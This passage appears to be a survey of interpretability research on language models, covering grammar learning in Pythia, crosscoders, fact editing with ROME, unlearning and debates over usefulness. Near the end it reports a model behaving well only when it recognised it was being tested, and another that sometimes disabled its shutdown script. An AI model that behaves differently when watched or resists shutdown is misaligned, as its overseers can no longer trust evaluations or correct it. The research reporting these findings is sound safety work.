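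"The keys to the cabinet" would therefore get the wrong verb in both early phases, first because "is" is common and then because "cabinet" is singular. "The key to the cabinets" would get the right verb at first, then the wrong one, then the right one again. The average score over all sentence types rises gradually and doesn't show these reversals.

With other verbs, the models first favored the plural, since plural forms such as "admire" are more common than singular forms such as "admires". The paper suggests that models learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. This would also explain why the phases came later for verbs whose singular form is two tokens long. To predict the second token from the noun, a model has to use the token two positions back instead of one. The study examined only outputs and describes its analysis as exploratory.

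Yao and colleagues traced what happens inside pythia-1b. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model already chose the right verbs in 99.0% of their sentence pairs, more than the 94.8% at the end. But the mechanism kept changing:

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Effect of the layer 15 head | Effect of the layer 13 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
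| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The second column gives the estimated number of neurons needed to account for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. For each head, the table gives the smaller of its effects under ablation and activation patching.

Anyone who had explained agreement at step 2,000 would have named a different head and hundreds more neurons than someone explaining it at the end of training. By then, the layer 15 head was nearly one of Saphra's leftovers, at least for agreement. Many of the important neurons stayed the same but came to work through the layer 13 head instead. Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they haven't tested this.

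### One set of features for several checkpoints

Yao and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to trace. Researchers who want to find features without choosing them in advance could train a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but the results would be hard to compare. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that features are numbered differently in each autoencoder, and that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

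A sparse crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints. Let x_c be the activation for a token at checkpoint c. The crosscoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one list of feature activations, f, and rebuilds each x_c from that list:

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

Each feature has one activation per token, computed by summing over the checkpoints, but a separate direction for each checkpoint. Training penalises the product of a feature's activation and the length of its direction, added up over all features and checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help rebuild an early checkpoint's activations, its direction there shrinks to almost nothing. Researchers can track this length across checkpoints to see when the feature formed.

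A feature can be present without affecting the choice of verb, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a causal measure. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is how much the model's preference for the right word changes when the feature is set to zero. They estimated it from gradients and compared it across checkpoints:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|

The sum again covers all the checkpoints. A feature that scores 1 at one checkpoint matters only at that checkpoint. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", scored 0.02 after pythia-1b had read 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion.

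The team studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They picked checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed markedly and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer. They tested subject-verb agreement with BLiMP and two multilingual collections.

In Pythia, the features that mattered early often responded to particular pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, more general features had appeared, including the one for plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then levelled off, but the features kept changing. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", scored 0.82 at the last checkpoint. Many features mattered at both later checkpoints, while others faded.

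A feature for prepositions scored 0.99 at the last checkpoint, which means it had almost no effect on agreement before then. Yao and colleagues similarly found that, in the same model, the preposition contributed almost nothing to the layer 13 head's effect early in training but about 18% by the end. Neither study tests whether the two findings are connected.

In BLOOM, features important for agreement tended to become less tied to one language. Early in training, for example, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages concerned punctuation.

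RelIE scores don't show whether a feature helps or hurts the right answer, or whether the total effect is large. The researchers labelled the features by hand and found early ones harder to interpret. They also warn that gradient estimates don't guarantee a causal effect. Because a comparison includes only three checkpoints, they can tell that a feature started to matter between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, but not exactly when.

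In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied features in 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 and persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is consistent with the fading that Bayazit and colleagues saw, because Ge and colleagues measured the length of a feature's direction, and a feature can remain in the model after it stops mattering for agreement. In a sample of 100 features whose complexity a language model had rated, more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

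Most features also changed direction drastically around step 1,000. A probe trained on the finished model could therefore miss a feature that was already present at an early checkpoint.

### Random seeds and scarce checkpoints

A history of training based on one run may depend a lot on chance. To study this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of five Pythia models nine more times for *PolyPythias*, with new starting weights and a new order of training text each time. Including the originals, there are 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each.

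Linguistic information appeared at about the same time in training in all the models. Probes for seven features, including parts of speech and dependency links, started to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. But models with similar scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Copies of the same model had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

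The circuits also differed in their details. In the ten copies of Pythia-410m that Yao and colleagues examined, the most important head for agreement at the end of training was anywhere from layer 16 to layer 23, the last layer. In six copies, a different head had been most important at step 2,000. The number of subject neurons fell sharply during training in all eight normal runs, to final counts between 6 and 58. Agreement in these models probably comes to depend on fewer neurons and a few late heads, but a claim about a particular head applies only to one copy.

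The other two runs had spikes in their loss. One of these runs could still handle agreement afterwards, but none of the 12 neurons most important at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. A behavioural test of agreement alone would have missed this change.

Few public collections allow such comparisons. Van der Wal and colleagues list a set of 25 BERT models, but only five have intermediate checkpoints. Chen and colleagues found those checkpoints too far apart to show the sudden rise in syntactic attention. Ten GPT-2 runs, across two model sizes, have 600 checkpoints each. Another team trained ten models with 7 billion weights but did not release the checkpoints. The new Pythia runs stop at 410 million weights because larger models would have cost too much to train.

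Early checkpoints are especially scarce. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) compared how linguistic properties relate to the geometry of hidden states in Pythia and Apertus, another open model. The earliest Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as pythia-1b needed to learn agreement. The broad pattern was already present by then, so its formation was visible only in Pythia.

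### What a developer could do with a model's history

Developers can save as many checkpoints of their own models as they have storage for, and analyzing them takes little compute compared with training the model. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a billion-weight model takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers hope to recognise a bad training run early and stop it. Van der Wal and colleagues grouped checkpoints into stages using statistics of their weights, and the two unstable runs left the normal sequence of stages long before their test scores fell. But the team could not reliably predict a run's final performance from its stages until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when stopping would save little computation.

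Finding a missing ability is more realistic. Separate scores for each type of sentence can show that a checkpoint still matches the verb to the nearest noun, even when its average score looks good. This takes only a behavioural test, though a crosscoder might give a clue to the cause. For example, the features for Hindi suggest that BLOOM shares less grammar between Hindi and the European languages than among the European languages themselves. Bayazit and colleagues hope that such findings will help reveal where a model serves some languages badly, but they did not use them to improve a model.

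A developer might also respond by adding more Hindi or more sentences with attractors to the training text, though none of these experiments tried that. Adding English sentences with attractors may be unnecessary, since pythia-1b went from always preferring singular verbs to near-perfect agreement between steps 512 and 2,000 without this change.

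## Using explanations to debug and redesign models

Most research on model internals, like the study of BLOOM's features, ends without anyone trying to improve a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* collects cases where a finding led to a practical change, and describes them as "a relatively small fraction of the broader literature". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to such uses, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. This fits the evidence that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers as background.

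The paper calls research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness (how precisely the action is specified) and validation (how much evidence there is that it works). "This model may need help with attractors" is neither concrete nor validated. "Double the output of the head in layer 13" is concrete, but validating it requires measuring whether the model then writes "are" more often after "The keys to the cabinet", and whether it gets worse at anything else.

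The paper also recommends that researchers compare their methods not only with other interpretability methods but also with prompting and fine-tuning, which beat sparse autoencoders at steering in AxBench. This is a demanding standard, because a developer who could have made the same improvement after a behavioural test did not need to look inside the model.

### Debugging with word scores

People were using explanations to repair language systems well before anyone traced circuits. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 such studies and found a common procedure. People look at explanations of a model and give feedback, which the developer uses to update the model.

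In a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The training posts contained many accidental clues to the topic, such as one contributor's punctuation habits. Crowdworkers saw LIME's word scores for ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier did better on new text after each of three such rounds.

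Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that most of the studies dealt with text classification, where people without special training can understand the explanations. Only two used pretrained language models such as BERT. Three studies deliberately mislabeled training data to create bugs, and four simulated the human feedback.

Most studies explained individual predictions, which is a lot of work if someone has to read an explanation for every example. Explanations of the whole model are quicker to check but can hide details. One debugging system that relied on them worked better on obvious problems, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on subtle ones, such as differences between reviews of different kinds of product.

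Deleting words is also a crude remedy. If a model wrongly writes "is" because of "cabinet", a developer can't simply remove "cabinet" from the training text, since it is a valid subject in other sentences. The developer needs to change how the model uses the word, and can't tell how to do that from the word's score.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for more precise parts of a model to remove. They treated sparse autoencoder features as the model's parts and searched for those that affect a chosen behaviour.

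They first applied the method to agreement in Pythia-70M. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", some features detected the number of the subject. Others detected the boundaries of the clause and helped carry the subject's number to the end of it, where the model chooses the verb. The circuit overlapped considerably with the one for subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, as in the cabinet sentence. However, the version the team labelled by hand had 86 parts and accounted for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

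The practical test used a classifier that read a biography and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The team trained it on Pythia-70M's activations, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

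To find out how, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature's activation a to zero:

effect of a = loss(a = 0) − loss(a unchanged)

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right label, so a positive effect means the feature was helping the classifier. They estimated these effects with integrated gradients instead of running the model once per feature.

This gave them a circuit of 67 features. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features to be irrelevant to the profession, including some that make words associated with women more likely. They set these 55 to zero so that the classifier could not rely on them and then, as an optional last step, retrained it on the same biased biographies.

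*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two larger models. The table shows the percentage of people whose profession the classifier identified correctly, first for everyone and then for the group on which it did worst, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: all | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: all | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: all | Worst group |
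|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

In Pythia, removing the features produced most of the improvement and lowered the match between the classifier's answers and gender to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no connection. In the two Gemma models, removal alone helped much less, and the classifier needed retraining to perform nearly as well as one trained on balanced data.

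In a simpler method, the concept bottleneck, the classifier receives only scores for how strongly a biography relates to each concept on a list. It did much worse than the retrained classifier on Pythia. On Gemma-2-9B, it was nearly as good overall and slightly better for the worst group. A simple probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder did about as well as the bottleneck on all three models.

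The results of Yin and colleagues also raise doubts about whether this task requires a full circuit. Their method only ranks the features of a single layer by how well they predict the profession, using ordinary regression and no interventions. A person then picks out the features related to gender. After retraining, their method scored 95.1% on Gemma-2-2B and 96.9% on Gemma-2-9B, slightly better than the circuit-based method. Finding the features on the larger model took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the circuit-based method, not counting the time people spent reading them. The useful part of the explanation therefore seems to have been a list of features that a person could understand, and knowing which features caused which others seems to have added little.

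Readable features mattered in the original experiment. Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Later studies found the neurons of newer and larger models much easier to interpret, so a developer might succeed with neurons today.

Testing the classifier on a few biographies of male nurses would have revealed the bias just as well. A developer with enough such biographies could also have trained on them and reached 93.0% on Pythia without looking inside. Sparse feature circuits are meant for cases where nobody has these biographies, or where nobody knows which misleading clue to look for. Looking inside then has an advantage because a person can recognise a feature for gender without any labelled examples of male nurses.

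The experiment nearly meets the standard set by *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The action is exact, the improvement is large, and the method works on more than one model. But neither team compared the method with deleting names and pronouns from the biographies or asking a language model for the person's profession, which are the first things most developers would try.

### Facts as entries in a memory

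Research on factual knowledge offers the clearest path from a general observation about internals to a tool that changes them. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers of a transformer work as key-value memories. The first set of weights in such a layer detects a pattern, the key, and the second set adds the corresponding information, the value, to the hidden state. For example, the key might be "Space Needle" and the value might include "Seattle". (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.)

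The proposal included no actions for developers to take. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites it as an example of work that was low in concreteness and validation but gave later researchers a direction.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the idea into a method. To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact, they used a kind of activation patching called causal tracing. It requires three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

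1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer "Seattle".
3. They keep the noise but restore one of the saved hidden states. The effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in this run minus its probability in the second.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward layers mattered far more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed the subject's name.

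If this is right, it should be possible to replace a fact by changing the value stored for its key. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer as the memory. Let k be the key for the subject and v the new value. ROME computes

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model processes Wikipedia text, and is used to keep the change to other entries as small as possible. The team gets k by averaging the layer's activations at the subject's last token over several texts. They find v by searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes phrases like "The Space Needle is a".

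Researchers tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, because the model could not have learned these in training. A good edit should also work when the question is worded differently, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. The table shows the percentage of successes on GPT-2 XL.

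| Method | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns. It also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, the location causal tracing had identified. The team saw this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts. They did not intend ROME for practical use, since it changes one fact at a time. Each edit also works in only one direction. After an edit changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is in", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

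### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. A year later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked each fact separately. Causal tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of the 28-layer model GPT-J. If a fact's location matters for editing, edits to these facts should work better in the layers where tracing placed them.

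The researchers traced 652 facts and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there.

Part of the reason is that ROME almost always works. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the result did not depend on ROME's high scores, since the researchers got similar results with other editing methods, another model and stricter measures of success. They also tried tasks where location should matter more, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

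They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same hidden state. Tracing shows where the model normally gets a fact, but an editor needs to know where a change would have the desired effect. The same could be true of grammar. The layer 13 head in pythia-1b carries the grammatical number of "keys" to "cabinet", but if such a model made mistakes with attractors, the easiest repair might be outside that head.

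Causal tracing is still useful despite this finding. It helped establish that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME works best there. But locating a fact in layer 18 doesn't show that layer 18 is the one to edit. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple facts in English and to models of up to 6 billion weights.

Later studies of editing strengthen the case for trial and error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning had looked weak partly because researchers used it badly. To change many facts, they trained the model on one until it learned it and then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one fine-tuning method's success rate on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7%.

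The team then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B at 160 places, one at a time, and the edits succeeded at almost all of them. The places differed mainly in how well the model handled new wordings and how much its other abilities suffered. Those recommended by earlier editing methods were often not the best. With better places and training in batches, fine-tuning beat the best specialised methods by an average of 33.72%. The developers needed access to the weights but did not need a theory of where the model stores facts.

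Editing methods also scored high partly because the tests were lenient. When the answer was a name of several tokens, the usual test supplied the correct first token before the model predicted the second, even if the model had got the first one wrong. It also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any later mistakes. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the models answer freely. Six editing methods then corrected an average of 38.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, compared with about 96% reported in earlier studies. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

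On these questions, ROME and a fine-tuning method scored almost the same for two of the three models, though ROME was clearly ahead on Llama-3-8b, with 69.1% against 56.0%. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists editing methods like ROME as examples of high concreteness and high validation. The concreteness rating is fair, because ROME is essentially a formula anyone can apply, but the validation rating is too generous if validation means evidence that the method would work for a developer.

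### Changing an answer and erasing information

Where a model stores information may matter more when the aim is to remove that information permanently. A model that says the Space Needle is in Paris might still contain the information that it is in Seattle. This may not matter when researchers are correcting a wrong fact, but it does when they are trying to remove someone's phone number.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) responds to Hase and colleagues by distinguishing components that look up a fact from those that put it into the required output form. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the second kind. Editing those components leaves the fact in the model, where a differently worded question may still bring it out. Editing the lookup components was more robust. On this view, Hase and colleagues showed that certain ways of locating a fact are unhelpful for editing, but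 did not show that its location is irrelevant.

Settling the matter requires knowing where a model stores a fact, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, therefore planted facts in chosen places. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on texts about invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights. Then they tested whether existing methods could delete the phone numbers, email addresses and other details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

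The methods meant to erase the details mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks could bring the information back even when the models seemed, from their answers, to have forgotten it. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true location of those weights, it erased the details thoroughly and the attacks were much less successful.

Knowing which weights hold a piece of information can therefore be very valuable, although current methods don't find them. The value may be lower outside the experiment, because normal training lets every text change any weight, and real facts could be spread so widely that no small set of weights holds them. The experiment does show that behavioural tests aren't enough here, because methods that hid the information without removing it would have passed a test of outputs alone.

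### Changing the training data or the design

Findings about models' internals have also influenced decisions made before or during training. For example, one such finding pointed to the mistranslated examples behind Claude's language switching. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes work by Newman and colleagues that builds on evidence that a model's hidden states can indicate that a statement is false even as the model writes it. They had a model generate texts, kept those that its internal signals marked as true, and trained it further on them. The model then made fewer false claims. This method required access to the model's internals because the outputs alone didn't contain the signal.

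Peysakhovich and Lerer used a model's internals while it was running. When a model has to answer a question from many documents, it often gives more attention to the relevant ones even when it fails to use them. They reordered the documents based on attention and got better answers. A behavioural test could have shown that the order of the documents affects the answer, but not which document to move. The method does not depend on whether attention weights explain a prediction, since they only need to be a good enough guide to relevance.

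Changes to a model's architecture would have the widest effect, because every model built to the new design would benefit. The paper's main example is how induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, for example, the head copies "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Researchers regard this as an important part of how transformers learn from examples in a prompt.

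Mamba is a state-space model. A transformer can go back to any earlier token, but a state-space model has to compress what it has read into a fixed-size summary. Older versions updated this summary the same way for every token, which made it hard to keep "Sally" and discard less useful words. Mamba's updates depend on the token, so it can be selective. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, induction heads directly influenced this part of the design because they provided a mechanism that older state-space models lacked.

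The claim is plausible, but the paper makes it in only one sentence. It defines an action as a decision that would have been different without a given finding, yet it doesn't examine whether this was true of Mamba's design. The designers could have discovered the weakness with a behavioural test, by checking whether an older model completed texts with repeated names. Even then, they would still have learned from research on induction heads why the test was worth running and which operation a new design had to support.

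## Scientific curiosity and the dispute over usefulness

Many researchers who look inside language models don't plan to repair or redesign anything. Some respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues said they value the work for its own sake. Such researchers usually have a specific question in mind. Those interested in grammar, for example, want to know whether a learner can acquire it from text alone and whether that learner forms the abstractions linguists have proposed.

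### Learning grammar from text

Noam Chomsky and many linguists after him have argued that children must be born with some knowledge of what a grammar can look like, because the speech they hear is too limited for them to work out the grammar of their language from it alone. A transformer starts with random weights and no such built-in knowledge, and it learns only by predicting the next token. When pythia-1b comes to prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it has learned a small part of English grammar from text.

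*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) notes that researchers have used models' success with much harder sentences to question whether inborn knowledge is necessary. Steven Piantadosi even titled his 2023 paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*.

The amount of training text weakens this argument. Pythia models read almost 300 billion tokens, thousands of times as many words as a child hears. Their success shows that a learner without inborn grammar can succeed with that much text, but not that a child could with far less. Boguraev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lan, Chemla and Katzir examined rare constructions, such as "I know which book you filed without reading", where "which book" is the object of both verbs. Models that learned from small collections of text had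 trouble with these constructions unless the researchers added suitable examples.

Marco Baroni, one of the researchers who found the number units in an LSTM, has proposed that linguists treat neural networks as theories of language. An untrained network is like a general theory, because its design limits which grammars it can learn. Once trained on English, the network is like a grammar of English, because it predicts which sentences speakers will accept. Linguists can check those predictions against people's judgements. For example, GPT-2's better results with plural subjects would count as a prediction about English speakers.

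A language model with a billion weights can predict which sentences people find acceptable, but nobody can learn why by reading the weights. A linguist who takes seriously Baroni's proposal to treat such models as linguistic theories therefore has a reason to study their internals, since it is hard to compare a theory with those in textbooks without being able to read it.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) that linguists can learn from language models but that the models don't make linguistic theory unnecessary. They regard models as working examples of a learner whose grammar comes from use and is a matter of degree rather than strict rules. Linguists still need their own concepts to decide what to look for in such a learner.

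### A test with questions and clefts

In "I wonder what the lion ate", the verb has no object after it, and the reader understands "what" as the thing eaten. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", which is called a cleft, also has a filler and a gap. Many theories hold that the two sentences share an underlying structure. But questions and clefts also have their own peculiarities, so a model could learn them separately.

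Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, Howitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on some filler-gap constructions and tested them on others, and the networks generalised little. Most of these studies looked only at the models' behaviour, which can't show whether a model that handles two constructions uses one mechanism or two.

Boguraev and colleagues therefore used interventions. They chose seven constructions and wrote pairs of sentences, one with a gap and one without. In the table, each example ends with the word or punctuation mark the model should predict.

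| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
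| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

Each construction came in four versions. The missing object was either a person or a thing, and either one or two clauses separated the filler from the gap.

The team used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the information that a gap is coming. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". If the team replaces the model's value along this direction with the value from "I know who the man liked", the model should instead end the sentence at "liked". They trained directions at every layer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and at every position from the filler ("who") onwards.

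The important step came next. They took a direction trained on one set of constructions and used it, unchanged, to swap activations in another construction, such as a cleft. They measured the effect as a change in log odds, took the largest effect across the layers at each position, and compared it with the effect on the constructions used in training:

relative transfer = effect on the tested construction / effect on the training constructions

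If a direction shifted the log odds by 6 for questions and by 4 for clefts (invented numbers), its relative transfer would be about 0.67. The value should be close to zero if the two constructions had nothing in common inside the model.

A flexible search can find directions that push a model towards an output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, as happened with "ever" and "never" in CausalGym. Two controls made this explanation less likely. One tested subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The boy that the man liked is". The subject is about as far from the verb as a filler is from its gap, but the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number. The other control compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, such as "liked" and "ran". A direction that only made a full stop more likely than "him" would also have worked on this control.

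On 400 new sentences per construction, the directions had a significantly larger effect on constructions left out of training than on either control. This was true at every position in the one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in the longer ones. Larger models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights gave similar results on smaller sets of 96 sentences. The correct next token differs between constructions, so a preference for one particular word can't easily explain the transfer. Pythia seems to have learned something that questions and clefts share.

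The shared mechanism doesn't fully match standard accounts of these sentences, which give no special role to the difference between people and things. Directions transferred less well from people to things, as when the filler changed from "who" to "what", even within a single construction. Boguraev and colleagues relate this to a known effect in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words are the same.

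Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions trained on other constructions, and common ones were slightly better sources of those directions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough for the model to develop robust mechanisms, which are then reused for rarer constructions that resemble them. There were two exceptions. Topicalisation is rare but benefited little, and relative clauses were the most common construction but didn't transfer widely. The researchers attribute both exceptions to the constructions' lack of similarity to the others.

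That frequency-based explanation is plausible, but it rests on seven constructions, and its account of the exceptions came after the results. The frequencies came from a separate annotated collection of English, not from Pythia's training text. A stronger test would be to train models on texts with different proportions of each construction and check whether the direction of transfer changes.

The mechanism also weakened across clauses. When the researchers applied directions from one-clause sentences to sentences such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked", the effect was strong up to the first noun, fell at the first verb, and recovered gradually towards the second verb, where the gap could finally appear. Boguraev and colleagues point out that a model that processes text from left to right can't distinguish these sentences from one-clause ones until it reaches a verb like "said".

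None of this establishes that people process the sentences in the same way, because a model could reach the right answers through mechanisms unlike those in a human brain. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge a related uncertainty about why the transfer was incomplete. Pythia may have captured a human rule imperfectly, or the human categories may themselves be fuzzy, since people make errors and nearly every theory of syntax allows exceptions. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiments also used only English sentences built from templates.

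Linguists can still use the findings to decide what to test in people. If the difference between "who" and "what" matters in Pythia, an experimenter could check whether reading a question about a person helps people process a cleft about a person more than one about a thing. The result would be evidence about people regardless of what turned out to be true of Pythia.

### The case for measurable problems

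Many interpretability researchers work at AI companies, and some of them doubt that curiosity should set their priorities. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had given up on complete reverse engineering. They want a project to have a distant goal connected with the safety of future AI and a measurable task on current models, called a proxy task, that would show progress towards the goal.

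Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the usual tests, the rate of harmful behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a detailed account of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

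Google DeepMind's researchers also say they made a mistake in their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. In the first six months, the researchers learned little about whether the method could make any activation interpretable. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

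One research team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given maths problems and told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they saw no need to examine its activations.

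The team leaves room for curiosity by letting its researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. They then have to find an objective way to check what they think they have learned. In one project on invented answers, researchers found by chance features that were active on names the model had learned facts about. When they changed these features, the model invented answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or declined simple questions it could have answered. Predicting such an effect is enough to count as a proxy task.

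The filler-gap study meets half of this standard. The researchers predicted which swaps should work, so they had an objective check on their explanation, but the study has no obvious connection to the safety of future AI. Nanda and colleagues want this connection because a finding can be true and intellectually satisfying without being important for their goal. They would be especially demanding of work on very small models, since its results may not apply to the newest models.

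The team concedes in an appendix that curiosity-driven research has sometimes been very fruitful and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much of the field should. They argue that there is probably too much of it already, because researchers enjoy it. They do not measure this, and they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

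*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives some support to the suspicion about incentives. It argues that reviewers accept interpretability papers for new methods alone and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". This would steer even researchers with no strong preference away from applications.

### Galileo's telescope

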